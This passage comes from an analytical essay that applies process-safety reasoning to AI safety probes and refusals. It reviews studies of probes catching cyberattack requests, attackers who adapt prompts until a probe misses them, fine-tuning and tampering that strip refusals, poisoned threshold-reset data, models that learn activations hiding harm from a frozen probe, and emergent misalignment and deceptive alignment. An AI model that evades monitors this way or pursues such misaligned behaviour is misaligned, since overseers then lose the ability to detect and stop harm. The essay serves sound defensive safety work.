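A critic of internal brakes can accept all this and still reply that whoever claims credit for a brake has the burden of proving that it doesn't fail when the model does.

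Process safety supports the critic. According to Bridges and colleagues, an analyst may not use the same work group, such as one operating shift, more than once in a scenario, even if two different people would act. This rule applies even without evidence that the two would make the same mistake. Anyone who claims that a safeguard fails less often than published data suggest must also be able to defend the figure "statistically and in writing". The Health and Safety Laboratory likewise requires companies to document evidence of independence. Similarly, the *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, help inspectors judge whether an operator's safety case satisfactorily demonstrates compliance with legal requirements.

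With this reply, the argument still holds in a weaker form, in which an internal brake gets no credit until someone produces evidence that it works in the scenario in question. This version is much easier to defend than the original, but it allows the brake to get credit through testing, which the original did not.

Bridges and colleagues show how evidence can change the credit. For a relief valve behind an isolating valve, the analyst must start with a failure probability of 0.1. The site can claim more credit after an independent audit shows that workers leave the isolating valve closed less than 0.5 percent of the time, or after it installs a more reliable way to keep the path open. Even the cautious figure of 0.1 rests on records from several companies. No comparable operating history exists for a probe on a newly released model, so its developers must rely on tests.

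### The Iris Cyber Probe

The most relevant test so far for misuse scenarios dates from November 2026. The Iris Cyber Probe, from Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, uses activations from a single layer of the company's Beam model to detect help with cyberattacks. The probe has about 350,000 weights of its own, compared with Beam's 501 billion. Unlike a simple linear probe, it carries information from one token to the next, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a conversation.

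Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations, many of them long records of agents using software tools. Some came from real use of deployed systems, some from outside suppliers, and others from an automated system that tried to make models misbehave. A language model divided each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation each, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless according to a detailed policy. This produced more than a million labelled examples.

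They then chose two thresholds, one for users' requests and one for the model's replies and actions, and adjusted them on a separate set of conversations until the probe raised a false alarm in at most 5 percent of the harmless ones. On 6,282 further conversations, the probe detected 93.1 percent of 25,004 harmful chunks and raised a false alarm in 5.4 percent of harmless conversations. With thresholds set for a 1 percent false alarm rate, it detected only 65 percent of harmful chunks.

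Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text of the conversations, detected 72.7 percent of harmful chunks at the 5 percent setting. Part of the probe's advantage may come from training on labels produced the same way as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. The difference nearly disappears for whole conversations, where the probe flagged 94.1 percent of those that contained some harm and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6 percent.

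The timing of the alarm also matters for an agent that can act. Of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, 795 got their first alarm only after the first harmful chunk had ended, and 168 got none. A late alarm can still stop the rest of a long attack, but it may come too late if the agent has already run a command from the first harmful chunk.

None of these figures is a conditional miss rate, because the test set was not limited to cases in which Beam's own safeguards had failed. A second experiment came much closer. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, adapting its attacks as it went. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe switched on, and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's response:

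| Measure | Before the probe | Still unflagged with the probe | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 15,507 | 1,282 (8.27%) | 87 (0.56%) | 14.7 |
| Behaviours with at least one successful attack, out of 88 | 77 | 16 | 4.8 |

The probe missed 87 of the 1,282 attacks that got past Beam's own safeguards, a conditional miss rate of 6.8 percent. This is good evidence that a brake can use the same activations as the model and still catch most of the attacks the model fails to refuse. In this experiment, the probe reduced successful attacks by more than the factor of 10 that engineers expect of a standard protection layer.

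The 6.8 percent figure cannot be compared directly with the 6.9 percent of harmful chunks that the probe missed in the main test, because the main test counted chunks in one set of conversations and the replay counted whole attacks in another. The closeness of the two figures therefore does not show that the probe's failures are independent of the model's. To check for independence, researchers would need to compare the probe's miss rates on Shade's successful and unsuccessful attacks.

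A persistent attacker also cares less about the average attempt than about whether any attempt works. Shade made about 176 attempts per behaviour. Of the 77 behaviours it obtained at least once, 16 still had a successful attack that the probe did not flag, a reduction by a factor of about 5. Gray Swan had supplied some of the conversations in the probe's training data, so Shade's methods may have resembled that data more than a new attacker's would.

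### Attackers who can test the probe

Shade adapted its attacks to Beam but got no feedback from the probe, because the researchers added the probe only when they replayed the attacks. The conditional miss rate of 6.8 percent therefore applies to an attacker who does not know the probe is there. An attacker who sees some requests blocked can keep changing them until one gets through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment shows how much difference this can make. One of their probes, a linear classifier on a middle layer of Vicuna, blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form. Their automated search then rewrote the requests, checking at each step whether the probe would block the new version. The probe blocked none of the 300 prompts the search finally chose. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, tried only about 24 prompts per request. It succeeded 21 percent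 of the time with the probe and 22 percent without it.

The Iris probe might not do as badly. Vicuna is a small model with weak safety training, and the probe in this test was much simpler than the Iris probe. The search got only a block-or-allow decision from the probe, but it also used the probabilities that Vicuna gave to possible answers, which many commercial services do not reveal. Still, a probe that had looked strong against plain requests gave no measurable protection against an attacker who could test prompts on it.

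The same kind of probe seemed to do better on Llama-2, where it blocked the final prompt for 48 of the 100 requests, but Llama-2 would have refused most of those 48 anyway. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model without any safeguards, only 1 of them succeeded. The block rate is therefore a poor measure of the probe's value as a second layer, which depends on blocking requests that the model would have answered.

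### When the model starts the harm

The database company also can't use the Iris results to estimate how well a probe would detect an unauthorised deletion that nobody asked for. In the replay, the probe flagged 1,195 successful attacks, 1,171 of them before Beam had begun its answer. Those attacks included a harmful request that the probe could detect from the start. If a model does something harmful during an innocent task, the probe has to recognise the harm from the model's own reasoning and actions. Alfano and colleagues designed their experiments around misuse by users, and leave open whether the probe would work on a model that was trying to evade it.

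Measurements are scarce for model-initiated scenarios, because researchers can't simply ask a model to go wrong on its own. The main comparison across safety techniques is the theoretical one by Dung and Mai. One of their seven techniques is representation engineering, which finds the internal representations of concepts such as honesty and uses them to change a model's behaviour. It includes activation edits and circuit breakers. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of training in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. For these two, their table gives the following verdicts:

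| Condition | Training on human feedback | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Holds up | Holds up |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | Holds up |
| The model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals | May fail | May fail |
| AI systems collude with one another | Holds up | Holds up |
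| Fine-tuning on a narrow task makes the model harmful in general | May fail | Holds up |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | May fail | May not matter: holds up |
| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | May fail | May fail |

Dung and Mai conclude that representation engineering fails in a different pattern from the other techniques, which makes it a valuable part of layered protection. For example, it does not depend on people's ability to judge a model's answers, so it might keep working on tasks too hard for human raters. They also expect it to help when narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful, because researchers have linked this change to particular internal representations. A later experiment by Cao and colleagues complicates that conclusion, because their activation edit made a previously safe model broadly harmful in the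 same way.

Representation engineering may hold up in three conditions where training on human feedback fails, but the training also fails in the two conditions where representation engineering does. In both of these, the harm starts with the model. In one, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals might pass its safety training and also trick a technique that developers apply afterwards. The other is dangerous generalisation, which can happen without any pretence. For example, the database agent might learn to ask before deleting records in short tasks, then stop asking after hours of work unlike anything in its training. Dung and Mai's main worry about representation engineering here is that combining it with training may teach a model to deceive more effectively.

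The paper's discussion is inconsistent on this point. According to one sentence, representation engineering is prone to deceptive alignment, the pretence described above, "but not to the others". The table and the detailed analysis of the technique both add dangerous generalisation, and according to a later part of the discussion, all but one of the seven techniques are prone to it. The sentence is probably a mistake, but a reader who relied on it would expect an activation edit or a circuit breaker to protect against a model whose safety training had generalised badly. According to the rest of the paper, both safeguards could fail in that case. The verdicts do not include probabilities, so an analyst can use them to decide which shared failures to test for but not to calculate credit.

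## What fine-tuning does to an internal brake

Fine-tuning can start a hazard scenario and disable the brake at the same time, as in the earlier example of the database agent trained on old clean-up scripts. A model has no partition between its tasks and its brakes, so training for a task can alter the weights or activations that a brake depends on.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or make the model more inclined to do harm, and an analyst has to account for these effects separately. If it only weakens the refusals, the analyst should raise their probability of failure on demand. If it only makes the model more inclined to do harm, initiating events become more frequent, but a working brake still stops its usual share of them. The shared-failure fraction *s* rises only when the same fine-tuning does both. Most experiments measure only one effect. The results also depend on whether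 a company customises a model for ordinary work, makes it harmful by accident, or sets out to remove the brake.

### Ordinary customisation

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They tested the models as released and after two amounts of extra safety training, and measured the share of harmful requests that each model answered:

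| Model | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
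| with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Like circuit breaker training, LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. It did much less damage than fine-tuning all the weights, but the damage grew with the number of examples. The extra safety training produced a perfect score before fine-tuning but little protection afterwards, so a company that tested its model only before customising it would have learned almost nothing about how safe the customised model was.

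The runs that changed all the weights also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69 to 55 percent, a loss that a company would probably notice. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is more worrying because it lowered the released model's score by only 3 points, leaving little outward sign of a change. If we treat the share of harmful requests answered as the failure rate of the refusals, their risk reduction factor fell from about 16 to about 2 in that run.

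Choosing the training examples carefully helped only partly. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with its safety training, the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

The model could still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer and found that the signal for refusing still rose in the later layers, but a signal for complying rose earlier and higher. After the 100-example runs, training on just ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0 percent. Forcing the reply to begin with an apology, with no further training, cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one version of Llama.

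Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97 percent of the original's preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the damage is in the last layers, but it is weak evidence because the final activation almost entirely determines the next token, wherever the damage arose. The easy repairs are more convincing, and suggest that fine-tuning mainly breaks the link between detecting harm and refusing. A probe can still work after that kind of failure.

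Circuit breakers might last longer, since they disrupt the harmful answer itself. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a later extension of the method on Llama-3-8B. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's average harmfulness was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. These averages are pessimistic because Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that did the most damage.

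### Accidental harm from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also create a harmful tendency that nobody wanted. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

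Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for flaws, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Old clean-up scripts that delete before they check might be the same kind of training data, though the experiment did not test anything so mild.

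The fine-tuned models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. So the fine-tuning had created a source of harm and left the refusal training largely intact. But the refusals were of little use because no one had made a harmful request, and they would not count as a layer of protection in this scenario.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a larger experiment. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Their score runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, while Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. No model's average refusal rate moved by more than about 6 percentage points, so a company that checked its customised model by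 counting refusals could miss most of the change.

A short list of test questions can also miss an effect of fine-tuning. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but it made the models' answers more discriminatory.

The newest models are not necessarily immune, even though the two most recent releases had the lowest scores. The LoRA training left parts of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its score. Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive despite its low overall score. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once.

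Screening the training data does not fully solve the problem either. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on data with no malicious content, at rates of 5.9 percent for a dataset of aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent for one of scatological preferences. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 produced sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though a person reading them would have found nothing objectionable.

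Other work suggests that narrow fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the activations that exists before fine-tuning. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, but editing the weights afterwards did not eliminate it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

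This fits Dung and Mai's expectation that methods based on internal representations would hold up against narrow fine-tuning. However, the successful edit acted while the weights were changing, so it shows how to prevent the harm during training but isn't evidence that a brake would work after training. The result does give some hope for probes, because they should be able to detect a tendency that runs through known directions.

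### Removal by someone who holds the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, including people who want to remove the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Tampering could make every model help with harmful requests while keeping at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

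Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. The one with circuit breakers did not clearly do better than the ordinary model. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, did best and lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack after Hossain and colleagues adjusted the defences' settings, so tamper-resistant training may at least increase the effort an attacker needs.

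Developers' claims about their own defences warrant caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the model's initial training data. The resulting models appeared to withstand more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Filtering leaves out the knowledge an attacker wants rather than stopping the model from using it, so it is not a brake. This can work for specialised knowledge about biological weapons, but it could not protect the database company, because an agent that manages databases has to know how to delete a record.

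A trained-in brake therefore should not count as a layer of protection in a scenario where someone already has the weights and wants to misuse them. A probe should not count either, because that person can run the model without it.

### What happens to a frozen probe

Probes could be more useful in the other two cases, provided that they still work after the model is updated. Duan tested this by training linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applying the same probes after updating the models. The probes were used for four monitors. One looked for harmful requests, one for high-stakes situations and one for personal information, and the fourth separated requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.

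Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, on general instructions, safe behaviour and the removal of personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the added weights merged into the originals. The last was QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model. Duan placed probes at six depths in each model and trained each probe five times on different samples. Each combination of model, monitor, update, depth and sample is one cell. Three forms of quantization were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells.

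Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
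|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, basic | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, adjusted to activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning made about one probe in seven unusable, while quantization made none unusable. This is probably because quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve what the model computes.

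Fine-tuning affected some monitors much more than others. Duan's rates imply that personal-information probes account for more than three-quarters of the unusable cells. Two of the seven fine-tunes directly changed how the models handle such information, which may partly explain this. The probes for harmful requests became unusable in only about 6 percent of fine-tuned cells, and the refusal probes in none. But the harmful-request probes still often got worse, and with false alarms held at 1 percent, their median detection rate across all the updates fell by 10 percentage points.

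Duan then checked whether the information had disappeared or only moved. In 42 cells, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so the information was still there.

A two-number example shows how a probe can fail after fine-tuning. Suppose activations average (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, and the probe uses only the first number. After fine-tuning, the averages are (3, 4) and (3, 0). They are as far apart as before, but they now differ only in the second number, which the probe doesn't use. The probe still scores every request, and the scores may look normal. The company would discover the failure only by retesting the probe on examples it already knows to be harmful or harmless.

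The probes were easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a mathematical map that turns the new activations back into the old ones. The frozen probe then read the mapped activations. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard for a repair was lenient, requiring only half of the lost performance to be recovered, but the actual recovery was usually much better. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to their original AUC of about 0.86.

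These were small models, and most of the tests used only the user's prompt. Duan also tested probes on the model's response in 12 cells, where they lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes. Twelve cells is a small sample, but the difference matters for a database agent because its harmful commands may follow an innocent request.

### Why some probes survive a larger change

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) seems at first to contradict Duan. Tsatsos trained harmful-request probes on four base models, which have had no training as assistants, and applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from that base. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model, a far heavier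 change than a small LoRA fine-tune.

The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original type of prompt and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source.

Some of this follows from geometry. If two directions were once aligned and one rotates by 30 degrees, the probe should keep cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the separation between the classes. A loss of that size has little effect on an AUC that is already near 0.9. The probes on the distilled models kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent that the angles predicted. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect it.

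Differences in method may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Tsatsos tested only harmful-request probes, which were not the fragile ones in Duan's experiment, and chose the layer where they worked best. Duan tested probes at six fixed depths, whether or not those were good places for a probe. The studies also used different models and took probe readings from different tokens. Neither the amount of training nor the angle of rotation reliably predicts whether a probe still works, and Tsatsos recommends testing that directly.

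Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. It too lost little performance after light fine-tuning, except on the largest of four models. When they used it to compare the activations of ordinary and emergently misaligned models, it detected the misalignment better than a method that used only the models' text, but not as well as the best existing methods.

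That last test comes closest to what an analyst needs to estimate *s*. Duan and Tsatsos measured how often an update makes a probe fail, but their updates were not meant to make the model harmful. The fraction *s* depends on how often a probe fails after updates that make the model harmful.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC is also limited because it measures only whether harmful examples score higher than harmless ones, while a working probe also needs a threshold. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but an upward shift pushes more harmless requests over the threshold and a downward shift drops more harmful ones below it.

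Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 tests on 16 public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then froze it. In ten tests, the update at least doubled the false alarm rate. In one, it cut the rate by at least half, which usually means that the probe also catches less harm. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058, so all 18 would have passed Duan's criteria.

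Most of these errors were false alarms, but too many false alarms are also a hazard. An employee who has to handle fifteen times as many may start to dismiss them or raise the threshold by guesswork.

Shire and Kim could usually correct the false alarm rate without new labels by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. Duan's realignment was not enough by itself. One version preserved the AUC but left the false alarm rate well off target in every case tested. A company that realigns its probe should therefore also reset the threshold.

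Fine-tuning can also make a probe unreliable if developers use its score as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers rewarded models for activations that a probe classified as harmless. When the probe stayed frozen, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary while the harmful behaviour continued. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, harmful answers became much rarer, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. So a probe can help train a model, but a frozen probe used in training should not also serve as evidence that the training worked.

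### Who may change the weights

Process safety engineers consider how programming access to ordinary functions could affect a safety function, and they are required to review a change before making it. Assessing an internal brake therefore starts with establishing who can fine-tune the model.

If the database company rents a model it cannot alter, its staff cannot damage the brakes by fine-tuning. But the developer may replace the model on a schedule the company does not control, so the company needs notice of each update and evidence that the developer has tested the brakes again. If the company fine-tunes the model itself, it must test the brakes again itself. If the weights are public, no procedure binds the people who might remove the brakes.

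The studies above also indicate that a retest should include harmful requests, to check whether customisation has weakened the refusals. The company can't detect emergent misalignment this way, so it also needs to give the agent innocent tasks and check a wide range of its behaviour. To retest the probe, it needs stored examples of both harmless and harmful activity, and should measure false alarms and missed cases at the threshold in use.

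Retesting a brake after fine-tuning can greatly increase the protection it provides. In the earlier example, fine-tuning had disabled the refusal training in 30 of 100 attempted deletions, and 37 of the 100 got through. Suppose that retesting catches the problem in 27 of those 30 cases and the brake is repaired. Three deletions then get through because the brake is still disabled, and about 10 of the other 97 get through because a working brake sometimes fails. The risk reduction factor rises from 2.7 to 7.9, even though a working brake fails just as often as before.

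A spot check may be enough after quantization, which rarely damaged Duan's probes. Duan also trained a statistical model to predict in advance which probes an update would damage most. The model ranked the probes fairly well, even for types of update missing from its training data. Duan presents it as a way for a company to decide which probes to test first, and warns against using it to skip the tests.

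A new steering vector, or a new strength for an old one, should trigger the same retest as fine-tuning, even though the weights don't change. Cao and colleagues took steering vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and each vector made an unaltered model more harmful. They note that operators could store such vectors in a database and retrieve them as needed.

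The stored examples need protection too. Shire and Kim replaced 1 percent of the harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, then reset the threshold. The probe then flagged less than 2 percent of harmful prompts. In another experiment, an attacker who controlled the update itself reduced detection of one category of harm in three of five attempts. Both checks that needed no new labels missed the drop, but a set of labelled harmful examples that the attacker had not used revealed it. The people who fine-tune the model should therefore not be the only ones who hold the examples for testing it.

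## What unfamiliar inputs do to an internal brake

A brake can fail even if nobody changes the model's weights. The inputs may drift away from those the developers trained and tested on, and both the model and its brake may then do worse. The brake's independence depends on whether it fails on the same unfamiliar inputs that make the model misbehave.

Suppose the database agent handles 9,000 familiar tasks and 1,000 tasks unlike any in its training. It attempts an unauthorised deletion in one familiar task in 1,000 and one unfamiliar task in 20, for a total of 9 + 50 = 59 attempts. A probe misses 10 percent of harmful commands in familiar tasks and 30 percent in unfamiliar ones. If the company tested the probe on harmful commands spread evenly over all the tasks, it would measure a miss rate of 12 percent. But most of the agent's attempts come from unfamiliar tasks, so the probe misses about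 16 of the 59, or 27 percent. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the failures of the agent and the probe overlap because the same inputs are hard for both.

Even 27 percent may be too low, because the calculation treats the probe's misses as independent of the agent's errors within the unfamiliar tasks. If whatever causes the agent's errors also keeps the probe from detecting the command, the probe could miss all 50 of those attempts.

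### Recognising harm without refusing it

If an unfamiliar format leads the agent to represent live records as test data, a probe fails along with the refusals. If the agent still represents deleting the records as unauthorised but goes wrong at a later step, the probe could detect that representation.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The researchers found the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal at the last of the fixed tokens that separate the instruction from the reply. When they steered models along the harmfulness direction, the models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harmfulness.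 Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

Latent Guard, a detector built on this signal, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. In its developers' tests, it did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe requests.

A model's harmfulness and refusal directions can be distinct and still fail together, because the model computes both from the same text. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks work by suppressing both directions before the model begins its answer. Researchers therefore have to measure how often the harmfulness signal survives when refusal fails.

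### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, for example about weaknesses in code.

They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds on other short prompts. Every test set differed from this data in some way. For the long-context tests, they placed harmful requests before, after or inside large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used conversations that gradually turned malicious, published jailbreaks, and attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

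The linear probe averages its scores across tokens, so it can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 50 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.7, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a very long prompt the many harmless tokens can still pull the score down.

The newer designs take a maximum instead. MultiMax probes look for several learned patterns and keep the highest token score for each. Rolling attention probes calculate a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keep the highest average, which would be 5 in the example. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, tried about 2,500 designs and produced one similar to MultiMax.

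The table gives results for the main designs and for three Gemini models that classified the text of the prompts. The overall error is much lower than the miss rates because it is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: several turns | Missed: published jailbreaks | Missed: disguised as stories | Overall error |
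|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
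| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The new designs largely solved the problem of length. Training on long prompts worked too, but cost 22 times as much. Taking the maximum score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more chances for a stray high score. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

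Other changes in the input remained difficult. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further study, missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though it had been trained on such attacks, and more than 40 percent of the disguised attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both but missed over three times as many published jailbreaks as the probe. Flash and Pro had lower overall error than the best probe in Kramár and colleagues' own figures, although they write in one passage that this probe outperformed all the language models.

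Sending the prompts on which the probe was least certain, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe and Flash therefore probably make partly different mistakes.

That result compares the probe with another detector, not with Gemini's own refusals. The disguised requests are a closer test of the probe on attacks that Gemini would have helped with, because software checked that the model's response to each was harmful. But Kramár and colleagues also used a "helpful-only" version of Gemini in their work, so the public model might have refused some of these requests.

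### Why average accuracy is not enough

Simple probes can fail badly even on an ordinary list of harmful requests compiled by another researcher. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion weights. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same collections as the training data, but they caught between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests in two unseen collections.

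To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three of the models still classified between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless requests as harmful. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. The probes had evidently learned to detect phrasing and vocabulary more than harm. The activations may hold better information than such probes use, since Frank found that the same keyword produced different internal scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it.

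None of these figures shows whether a probe is independent of the model's refusals. Even if a probe catches only 10 percent of an unfamiliar collection, no request gets through if the model refuses the other 90 percent. A probe that catches 90 percent adds nothing if the model refuses all of those same requests. To find out how much the two overlap, researchers have to record what the model and the probe each do with the same request.

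### Requests that the model would answer

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had a language model rewrite 647 harmful requests as indirect, direct or blunt versions that asked for the same thing. For example, a direct version might ask how to take an elderly woman's money without her noticing, while the indirect version asks how a character in a story might do it. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 and judged that at least 97 percent kept the same request.

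Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. Softer wording still drew harmful answers. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and two automated graders both found a harmful answer to 297 of these.

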